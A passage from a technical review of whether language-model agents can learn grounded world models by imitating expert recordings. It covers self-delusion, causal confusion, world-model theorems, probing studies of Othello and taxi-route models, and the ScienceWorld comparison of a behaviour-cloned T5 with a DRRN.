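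Both results are correct. A clone with an independent 1 per cent error at each of 50 steps departs from the expert in about 39 per cent of attempts. Foster and colleagues' theorem does not lower that figure, but it rules out an error rate per step that stays at 1 per cent as the task gets longer, provided the number of recordings stays large enough. A longer recording also contains more examples to learn from.

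Language models come close to meeting these conditions. They train on log-probability and use the same parameters at every step, and the reward in BabyAI-Text never exceeds 1. The doubtful condition is that the available policies include the expert's. When Foster and colleagues lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps in a walking simulation and the Atari game Beamrider, the clone's shortfall did not grow. It did grow with length when they trained small transformers to close strings of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the more complicated policy that longer strings require, which makes the condition harder to satisfy.

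If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the old dependence on the horizon can return. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares cloning with DAgger in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state. Cloning got much worse as the horizon grew, and DAgger less so. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect with policies that could match the expert, so *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert may be the main cause, rather than a shortage of recordings. The kart experiment fits this explanation because the learner could only compute its steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours, which a human driver presumably does not do.

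The problem is worse for robots because a robot arm's movement can be slightly off, unlike a text command, which is either right or wrong, and the arm's physics may magnify the error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as fast as $2^T$. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and others that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent such growth in the worst case. The worst case need not be typical, since Foster and colleagues' walking simulation also involved continuous movements and showed no such effect.

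If rewards accumulate at every step, so that the maximum total grows with $T$, the clone's shortfall may grow in proportion to $T$. Foster and colleagues prove that letting the learner act and question the expert cannot improve on this in general, but they construct special cases where acting helps a great deal. In one, a certain state reveals which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never visits it. No recording contains that state, and DAgger is not designed to seek it out. A learner that deliberately visits it can identify the expert's policy almost immediately. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it shows that freedom to experiment can help where exposure to one's own mistakes does not.

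### When the expert knows more than the learner

More recordings do not help if the expert acts on information that the learner never receives. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain why with a game called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

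Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what the player finds. In half of the recordings the expert opens box 1 and finds a prize, and in the other half the expert opens box 2 and finds a prize. A perfect model of these recordings gives each box a probability of one half as the next action. Once box 1 has been chosen, it reasons in effect by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1.$$

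It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, which is right if an expert chose the box. But if the model itself picked box 1, it picked at random, and the chance of a prize is one half. The prediction is then wrong because the model has treated its own action as evidence about where the prize is.

The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. Since the model chose without knowing $\theta$, its choice leaves the probabilities of $\theta$ unchanged:

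$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\sum_{\theta}P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a=1)\,P(\theta)=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion and conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because the expert's policy depends on $\theta$, and no policy based only on the sight of two closed boxes can reproduce it.

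In a game with one move, the mistake makes the prediction wrong but does not worsen the result, because no agent could succeed more than half the time without more information. The mistake does worsen results when the agent has to act again. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-button game similar to the one Schmied and colleagues used. The best button pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best button presses it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

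Suppose that a model of this expert presses button 3 and gets nothing. The failure should count against button 3, because it is three times less likely if button 3 is the best one than if another is. But an expert is six times more likely to press button 3 if it is the best. A model that counts its own press as evidence multiplies the two factors, $6\times\frac13=2$, and so doubles the odds it gives to button 3 being the best after seeing it fail. In one of the runs shown, such a model pressed button 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards, although another button was better. Of the three runs in which the model counted its own presses as evidence, two settled on a wrong button. In all three runs where it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pressing the best one. Three runs of each kind can only illustrate the effect.

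The problem disappears when the learner can see what guided the expert. If a label on the box showed where the prize was, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. The problem nearly disappears when the observations are detailed enough to reveal the hidden fact. For example, an expert who had seen a map might walk straight through the right door to a green ball in the next room. A clone without the map would go through some door and then act as if the ball had to be behind it. If the description of the new room lists everything inside, one observation can correct the error.

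When the fact $\theta$ remains hidden from the learner, Ortega and colleagues propose that the learner choose its own action while the expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's answer, but the attempt continues from the learner's action. This resembles DAgger in practice, but the reason for using it is different. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks if the clone can match the expert's action probabilities exactly, whereas self-delusion persists regardless of the model's size or the number of recordings it has.

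A fixed set of recordings cannot replace the expert in this procedure. If the expert opened box 1 in a recorded attempt and the learner opens box 2 instead, the trainer cannot tell from the recording what would have happened next. The trainer could look for another recording that begins with box 2, but the prize may have been in a different place that time. To learn from recordings alone, the trainer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew.

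In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, made a related argument about questions of fact. Suppose a trainer asks when a little-known composer died, writes down the correct year and fine-tunes a model to reproduce the answer. If the model already has this information, it learns to give it; otherwise, it learns to answer such questions with a precise year whether or not it has the information. The trainer, like the expert who has seen inside the boxes, may have information the model lacks. The year the model produces also becomes part of the text it conditions on, and in its training data a precise year usually came from someone who knew it.

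The trainer cannot solve this by writing "I don't know" for obscure questions, because a model that does know the answer then learns to withhold it. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than 75 per cent of the time on that kind of question. The scoring matters as much as the method, since the model would be encouraged to guess on everything if a wrong answer also earned 0. A trainer could also put each question to the model first, and write "I don't know" only where the model fails. This requires data from the model but not reinforcement learning, so the argument shows that the trainer needs information about the learner more than a reward.

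*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a clone can also go wrong because it receives too much information. Suppose a clone is trained on video that shows a dashboard light coming on whenever the driver brakes. It may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If the driver brakes for 100 frames and the light appears one frame late, this rule is wrong only in the first frame. That 1 per cent error looks small in a test on recordings, but a car that follows the rule never starts to brake.

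De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by displaying the previous action on the screen of Atari games, which made the clones play worse. Text agents could have the same problem. For example, Carta and colleagues' prompt includes the agent's last two actions, and an expert who has just gone forward will often go forward again. To find out which inputs cause the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues train one policy that works with any subset of its inputs, then choose a subset by running the policy or asking the expert a few questions. This takes some interaction, but much less than learning the task by trial and error.

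### Learning to experiment from recordings

An agent cannot learn from recordings what an unfamiliar button does, but it might learn from them how to find out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to someone who reads about past experiments in a textbook and then successfully carries out new ones. In their argument, the agent first changes each variable and watches what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. The agent can learn the first stage as a routine by cloning. If it follows that routine in a new system, it gets all the information it needs for the second stage.

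They tested this with small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influence others. The links, their strengths and the amount of noise changed in every attempt. An agent had five steps to explore, enough to set each variable once and observe the effects. It then received an instruction to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a transformer without letting it act. It learned by behavioural cloning from the actions of an expert program that explored every variable, inferred the links and chose the best intervention.

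In all of the training recordings, D had no direct or indirect influence on E. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The clone still earned close to the maximum reward. An agent that had only memorised which variables tend to matter would have failed to make E large, because changing D had never helped in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether the clone might have been using a simpler rule. One rule repeats whichever action gave the target variable its highest value during exploration. Another picks the action that changed the target most and reverses it if the change was downwards. Two more use only correlations between the variables. Over five training runs, the clone's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any of these rules.

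A second experiment made the exploration itself harder to memorise. Only five of the ten variables mattered in a given attempt, and a cue marked which ones. The training recordings omitted some sets of five. During training, the clone quickly learned to set each relevant variable exactly once and leave the others alone, even when tested on the omitted sets.

Self-delusion does not arise in this design because the expert has no hidden information. Like the clone, it starts each attempt without knowing the links, and it learns only from observations that the clone also receives. The recordings are also unusually helpful because they show well-planned experiments and were so numerous that the clone never had to train on the same attempt twice. Recordings of someone who already knows how a system works would contain few experiments to imitate. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work by Eliza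 Kosoy and others in which cloned agents did poorly at a related causal task.

The clone still has to act when it is used. In a follow-up test, it could not work out the links in a new system by observation alone. An agent may therefore need to interact with a new environment to discover how it works, even if it did not need to interact with any environment during training.

Lampinen and colleagues report a similar ability in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on next-word prediction. The model could apply the strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning. They also found that explanations in words can help a passive learner when actions alone are ambiguous. If the correct object in every recording is both red and round, the learner cannot tell from the expert's choices whether colour or shape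 matters unless a sentence gives the reason. Language may therefore supply some of the causal information that an agent would otherwise have to get by experiment.

### World models in competent agents

Other theorems show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to make good decisions after its environment changes. It knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To judge each patient's risk correctly, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

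Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes the best possible decision after every change from a large set, including random mixtures of changes. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of a certain type, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. The observer varies the proportions of a mixture until the agent's decision switches, then calculates the probabilities from the switching points. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction has errors, which grow in proportion to the shortfall as long as it is small.

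The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not alter the environment, such as diagnosis or classification. Walking to a green ball is a different kind of task, because every move changes what the agent sees next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result for agents of this kind. Their agent receives a goal made of up to $d$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this depth, it must succeed at least $1-f$ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate the probability $p$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

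$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-f)}}.$$

For an agent with $f=0.1$ and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501.

The observer extracts the estimate by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a door sticks, so "toggle" opens it only 80 per cent of the time. The agent can aim either for at most $k$ openings in 50 tries or for more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one goal. A competent agent aims for more than $k$ when $k$ is 10 and for at most $k$ when $k$ is 49. Its choice switches when $k$ is around 40, which gives an estimate of 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. An agent with no information about the door could not switch at the right place.

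The theorem requires an agent that can pursue goals over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. This is another reason for caution about tests that score single moves, because a clone may match an expert's next action in familiar situations but lack the broad competence the theorem uses to derive a world model.

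The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Language models usually violate both assumptions, since they often see only part of their surroundings and sample their outputs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the result requires $f$ below one half and the estimates are less accurate, but the error still goes to zero as the goals become deeper.

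These theorems hold however the agent acquired its competence. Richens and colleagues state theirs for any training method, and in their experiment, which used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent learned from sequences of random actions rather than actions it chose in order to learn. The world model they recovered became more accurate as the agent mastered deeper goals, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The theorems show only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it when planning, so they are consistent with the gap between representation and action that Okcu and colleagues observed.

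The theorems do constrain the data, however. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data fit several models equally well. Suppose an expert in a text gridworld toggles doors but never boxes. Two versions of the environment, one in which toggling a box opens it and one in which it does nothing, would produce identical recordings. A clone trained on them would have the same policy for both versions, so in one of them it would have to fail at some goal that depends on opening a box. Toggling a box once would show which version the agent is in. The model might also be able to tell from what it has read about boxes, provided that the environment follows the usual conventions.

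## What models trained only on text or records represent about the world

The theorems about competent agents show that a world model can be inferred from what an agent can do. Researchers have also taken models that have never acted, searched inside them for representations of the world, and tested whether those representations affect the models' output.

### Probes and edits

Probes, like the ones Okcu and colleagues used on their gridworld agent, are classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. To train a probe, a researcher records the activations in many situations, notes a fact about each situation, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, and fits the probe to predict that fact from the activations. If the probe is accurate in new situations, the activations contain information about the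 fact.

The probe may have computed much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations, so researchers compare it with one fitted to an untrained network or to shuffled facts. A harder problem is that a model may carry information without using it. Tree rings record past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that record to grow. To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers edit the activations until the probe detects a different fact, then let the model continue. If the output changes to match the new fact, the model was using that information.

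### Colours and directions

Colour is a natural test case because a text-only model is trained without visual input. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They located every sample in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. For the 18 most common colour words, they compared closeness in this space with the similarity of the words' activations in BERT and two other models of the time. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, reached 0.26 in BERT's best layer. This match was weak but statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a much simpler set of word vectors, reached 0.23, so a model can get much of this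 structure just from which words tend to occur together.

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from word vectors to colour coordinates. With BERT's vectors, the map explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than after a shuffle. With simple statistics about neighbouring words, the gain was at least 70 points. The high scores probably come from the method, which represented each colour sample by averaging the vectors of the words that people had chosen for it. Samples that look alike get similar names and therefore similar averages, almost regardless of what the vectors contain.

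Relations among words are of little use to an agent unless it can connect them to its environment. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples in a prompt are enough for a model to do this. Each example was a small grid of 0s with a single 1, followed by a word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast". After 20 examples, the model had to name the position in a new grid. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, was right 43 per cent of the time on eight compass directions. Random guessing would be right 13 per cent of the time, and four smaller GPT-2 models did no better.

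GPT-3 might have memorised similar grids from the internet, so the researchers rotated the labels. "North" might now mean east, for example. GPT-3's accuracy stayed about the same, at 46 per cent. It fell to 18 per cent when they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between the directions.

In a harder test, some of the words were missing from the examples. A model might see where "north" and "east" belong and then have to label "south" and "west". GPT-3 answered correctly 30 per cent of the time with normal labels, 29 per cent with rotated ones and 8 per cent with random ones. What it had learned from text about how directions relate helped it place the missing words, but it still got most answers wrong. Patel and Pavlick asked it only to name things, whereas an agent must also predict how a move will change its position.

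### A game board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole game so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. Each game was a string of square names such as "E6", and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

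On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on games it could not have seen was 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At best, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with more than 25 per cent when they applied the same method to an untrained network. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, misclassified more than 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the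 opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe can read the board in that form. A probe can therefore fail even when the model represents the information, because the researcher chose categories that differ from the model's.

To test whether the model uses its board, Li and colleagues edited single squares. Let $x$ be an activation, $p(x)$ the board that the probe reads from it, and $B'$ the same board with one disc changed. They repeated the step

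$$x \;\leftarrow\; x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(x),B'\big)}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They made the edit in several successive layers, because the later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have copied its answers for those boards from any game, so it must compute legal moves from its representation of the board.

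Later models give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

None of these models learned by playing, so records of other players' moves were enough. But random games cover many more kinds of position than expert games. When Li and colleagues trained their model on championship games instead, 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal and the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. That model was also trained on less than a hundredth as much data, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the experts' style of play.

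### Expert routes and random routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north, north, east. It does not name the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out the taxi's position from its moves.

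They trained models on three kinds of route:

- Shortest paths between the places where real taxi passengers got in and out.
- "Noisy" shortest paths, which they computed after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic.
- Random walks, which take a random street at every intersection and count wherever they end as the destination.

All three models produced valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96 per cent of the time, and the first nearly always found the shortest one. The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left enough moves to reach the destination.

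| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in training | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Tokens in training | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | Until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| With 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
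| With 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| With 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| With 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Shortest paths are expert demonstrations, so they never show a taxi that has left the best route and must find its way back. Similarly, the recordings in Ross and colleagues' video game experiments lacked the positions that a model imitating the expert reached by mistake. The random-walk model was also trained without driving, but its records covered such situations.

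The columns differ in more than the kind of route. The fairest comparison is between noisy shortest paths and random walks, because those two models are the same size. A lack of computation is unlikely to explain the noisy-path model's failure, since it processed about 8.4 billion tokens over its five passes, more than the random-walk model's 4.7 billion. But the random-walk model had three times as many routes to learn from. The result is good evidence that wide coverage matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of expert choices from the effect of the number of different examples.

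Vafa and colleagues argue that even the random-walk model lacks a coherent map, and that common tests are too easy to reveal this. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows that continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Their own test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The random-walk model passed only half the time. To draw a map that fit its routes, the researchers had to add streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets.

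Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same model's activations. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from these activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the model's representation of the taxi's position to another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with only 8 per cent when they added the representation of a random intersection instead.

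One proposed explanation for many of the model's errors is that it stops representing the taxi's position correctly. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. The pattern for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, a combination that is rare in training. The pattern for another intersection can then dominate, and the model chooses a turn that exists there but not at the taxi's true position. Strengthening the correct pattern throughout the journey raised success on a severe detour test from 63 to 72 per cent, which supports this explanation, although many failures remained.

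Beckmann and colleagues' results for the other two models are more troubling for expert-only data. They could identify only 13 per cent of intersections to the same standard in the shortest-path model and 17 per cent in the noisy-path model. Vafa and colleagues had reported probe accuracies above 90 per cent for both, but they averaged over test examples instead of counting intersections. Both models did represent and use the direction of the destination.

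### The law behind the orbits

A model can also predict its training data almost perfectly with a representation that is of little use for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' later positions. The researchers wanted to find out whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

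$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

which gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them.

A standard probe shows only what information is present, so the researchers tested how the model learned a new task by fine-tuning it on a limited number of examples to predict forces. A model that had organised its predictions around Newton's law should extend those examples correctly to other planets, but this one did poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

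*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model therefore had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. A model given the last 100 positions then encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and a model given only the last two encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly.

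Both models learned from the same kind of recording, so a model can represent the force without interacting with a planet. The model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, but the force would be more useful to an agent that could push a planet. After a push, an ellipse fitted to the old positions is wrong, but the agent can calculate the new orbit from the force once it has two new positions. Training on recordings of undisturbed orbits does not favor the representation that would still work after a push.

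### From a map to a move

An accurate representation of the environment is not enough for choosing good actions in it. Li and colleagues' Othello model tracks the board almost without error, but it would play poorly because it learned to predict random legal moves. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues could separate the ability to follow streets from the ability to reach a destination. When they removed the representation of the destination's direction, the model still chose streets that existed but seldom reached distant destinations.

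Larger language models can also form a representation from information in the prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it, according to work by Michael Lepori and others (2026) cited by Beckmann and colleagues. Okcu and colleagues' gridworld agent similarly moved in a direction it had correctly reported as blocked. Most of the detailed evidence still comes from small models of closed worlds with fixed rules, where researchers can check every state.

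In those worlds, a model can learn an accurate map from records alone and use it to choose its next move, if the records cover the environment widely. Records of experts who always take the best route are a weaker source, because a model can reproduce those routes without learning the streets around them. Such a model may look as competent as one with an accurate map until a detour forces it off the route.

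## The ScienceWorld experiment: a small interactive learner against a large imitator

In *ScienceWorld*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) compared a language model with 11 billion parameters, which learned from recordings of an expert, with a network of 1.5 million parameters, which learned by acting. The small network scored about twice as high. Researchers who doubt that a language model can become functionally grounded by copying experts often cite this result. Carta and colleagues cite it as support for the hypothesis that "grounding in the environment through direct interactions is crucial". In *STARLING*, Basavatia, Murugesan and Ratnakar (2024) conclude instead that a language model does not necessarily help an agent represent the text it reads, and they build their own agent from small networks that learn by reinforcement learning.

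### School science in a simulated house

By 2022, the best language models correctly answered more than 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions in school science exams. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether models could use this knowledge or only retrieve it, so they turned exam topics into experiments. For example, an agent has to find some ice and melt it, not just state that ice melts on a stove.

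The experiments take place in a text simulator of a house with 10 locations, including a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse, and up to 200 types of object. The agent can take 25 types of action, such as opening, pouring and connecting. Combining these with the objects gives roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, most of them meaningless. The simulator also simulates processes that continue without the agent. Water on a hot stove warms step by step until it boils, and a plant that gets no water dies.

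The 30 tasks range from finding an animal to repeating Mendel's experiments with peas. Each has at least ten variations, with different objects, room contents and starting points. The test variations include substances, animals and plants that never occur in training, so an agent that has practised boiling water may have to boil tin. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for useful steps such as turning on the stove.

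In one task, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The instructions say that the fork is around the kitchen, and that it belongs in a blue box if it conducts and in a green box if it does not. A successful attempt goes like this:

1. The agent walks to the kitchen and enters "focus on metal fork", which signals that it has chosen this object for the task.
2. It picks up the fork and carries it to the workshop, where there are a battery, some wires and a red light bulb.
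3. It connects the terminals one pair at a time until the fork is part of a circuit with the battery and the bulb.
4. It examines the bulb, which is on.
5. It moves the fork to the blue box.

An agent that has learned from text that metals conduct could put the fork in the blue box without testing it in a circuit. The simulator therefore has a second version of the task, in which the object has a name like "unknown substance B" and randomly chosen properties. A model that uses what it learned from text should do better with the fork than with the unknown substance.

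### The two agents and their scores

The small network is a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), a design for choosing among actions described in words. It starts with random parameters, so it has no knowledge from other texts. At each step, the simulator gives it a list of valid actions. The DRRN encodes the observation and each action separately, then estimates for every pair the total reward $Q(o,a)$ that the action would lead to. After each move, training shifts the estimate $Q(o_t,a_t)$ towards

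$$r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o_{t+1},a'),$$

the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action it can take next. Over many attempts, the reward for putting the fork in the right box raises the estimates for the steps that led there.

For the large model, Wang and colleagues took Macaw, a version of the T5 language model already trained to answer science questions, and trained it further by behavioural cloning on recordings of hand-written programs solving each task. They refer to "millions of expert demonstrations" in the abstract but give a count of 211,092 examples in the text, each a single step. The model's input was the task, the previous observation and action, and the current observation, and it learned to output the expert's next action.

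Many of the commands the clone wrote were invalid or useless, and its scores were zero. The researchers therefore had it write 16 candidates at each step and carried out the highest-ranked candidate that appeared on the simulator's list of valid actions. Both agents relied on that list, but the DRRN chose from it directly, while the clone had to write a command that matched one on it.

| Task | Random valid actions | DRRN | Clone with 11 billion parameters |
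|---|---|---|---|
| Boil a substance | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Test conductivity, named object | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Test conductivity, unknown object | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Find a living thing | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Find an animal | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Find a non-living thing | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Identify the longest-lived animal | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

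The DRRN scored higher on 27 of the 30 tasks and tied on one, so a few lucky results do not explain its lead. The clone scored slightly higher at finding a living thing and an animal. An agent that chose valid actions at random beat both at finding a non-living thing, a task that nearly any object in the house satisfies.

All the average scores were low, which limits what the experiment can show about knowledge from text. The clone did about equally badly with the fork and with the unknown substance. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents struggled with basics such as finding their way between rooms, so they never reached the point where knowing that metals conduct would have helped.

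### Whether acting explains the difference

The strongest evidence against the usual reading is in the same paper's appendix. Wang and colleagues also used behavior cloning to train a smaller Macaw model, with 770 million parameters, which averaged 0.17, the same as the DRRN. An ordinary T5 of that size, without the training on science questions, reached 0.15. The twofold gap is therefore between the DRRN and the larger Macaw clone, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that this clone did worse because of its training settings.

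The list of valid actions also gave the DRRN an advantage. The DRRN never had to learn which commands the simulator accepts, and the list contains hints about what an agent can do with a fork or a wire. The clone could have chosen from the same list if the researchers had computed the probability it assigned to each command, as Carta and colleagues did with their six commands.

The DRRN also had far more practice. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the simulator for 100,000 steps each, and their listed computing requirements imply that they did this separately for every task. The DRRN therefore had 800,000 steps of practice per task, compared with about 7,000 in the clone's recordings. The comparison was apparently between 30 DRRNs, each trained on one task, and a single clone trained on all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that interactive learners are "more sample and parameter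 efficient". For these two agents, the claim about parameters is right, but the claim about samples holds only if one also counts the text the clone was trained on before the recordings.

Two other agents in the study learned by acting and did worse than the DRRN. KG-A2C, which builds a graph of the objects it has seen, averaged 0.11. CALM, where a language model proposes actions and a network trained by RL picks one, averaged 0.05, less than the large clone. Neither used the list of valid actions, so their scores do not isolate the effect of acting either. A fair test would train the same model both by acting and by imitation, as Carta and colleagues later did in their gridworld.

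### Better clones

Later in 2022, *Behavior Cloned Transformers are Neurosymbolic Reasoners* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues) found the opposite ranking on four shorter text games about arithmetic, map reading, sorting and tidying a house. A cloned T5 averaged 0.72 and the DRRN 0.20. When the agents could also use tools, such as a calculator and a route finder, as extra actions, the T5's average rose to 0.99 and the DRRN's fell to 0.14.

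In the arithmetic game, an agent should read a problem, then pick up the bundle with the matching number of objects. The researchers suspect that the DRRN often picked up the right bundle without reading the problem, so the reward reinforced a lucky choice that would be wrong in the next game. The expert always read the problem first in its recordings, which also showed the clone how to use the tools. The researchers warn that their result does not prove the DRRN incapable of learning to use them. In *Large Language Models Are Neurosymbolic Reasoners*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave a prompted model the tools, the valid actions and some written advice, and it averaged 88 per cent on these games without recordings of its own.

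In *SwiftSage*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a much better clone on ScienceWorld itself. It had 770 million parameters, like the one that tied with the DRRN, and averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 16 for the DRRN in the same evaluation. It learned from only 62,083 steps, because Lin and colleagues had removed many examples of over-represented tasks and of uninformative actions such as closing doors. They also gave the model a longer memory, with its last ten actions, their results and a list of the rooms it had visited. They credit these two changes for the improvement, but there were other differences, such as letting agents teleport between rooms, which the 2022 simulator allows only in a simplified mode.

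The clone got full marks for finding living things and animals, but scored only 15 for boiling a substance and 6 for measuring an unknown boiling point. When the stove was broken, it tended to repeat useless actions. The expert's recordings contained only the shortest correct solutions, so they did not show how to recover.

Lin and colleagues addressed this with GPT-4 rather than RL. Their system handed control to GPT-4 for a new plan when the clone earned no reward for five steps, wrote an invalid command, met an unexpected result or faced a critical decision. The combination averaged 85, while three methods that relied on GPT-4 for every move scored between 34 and 45. An agent could therefore do well in ScienceWorld without any training by acting there, although GPT-4 needed information about what had gone wrong in the current attempt.

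### Learning from failed attempts

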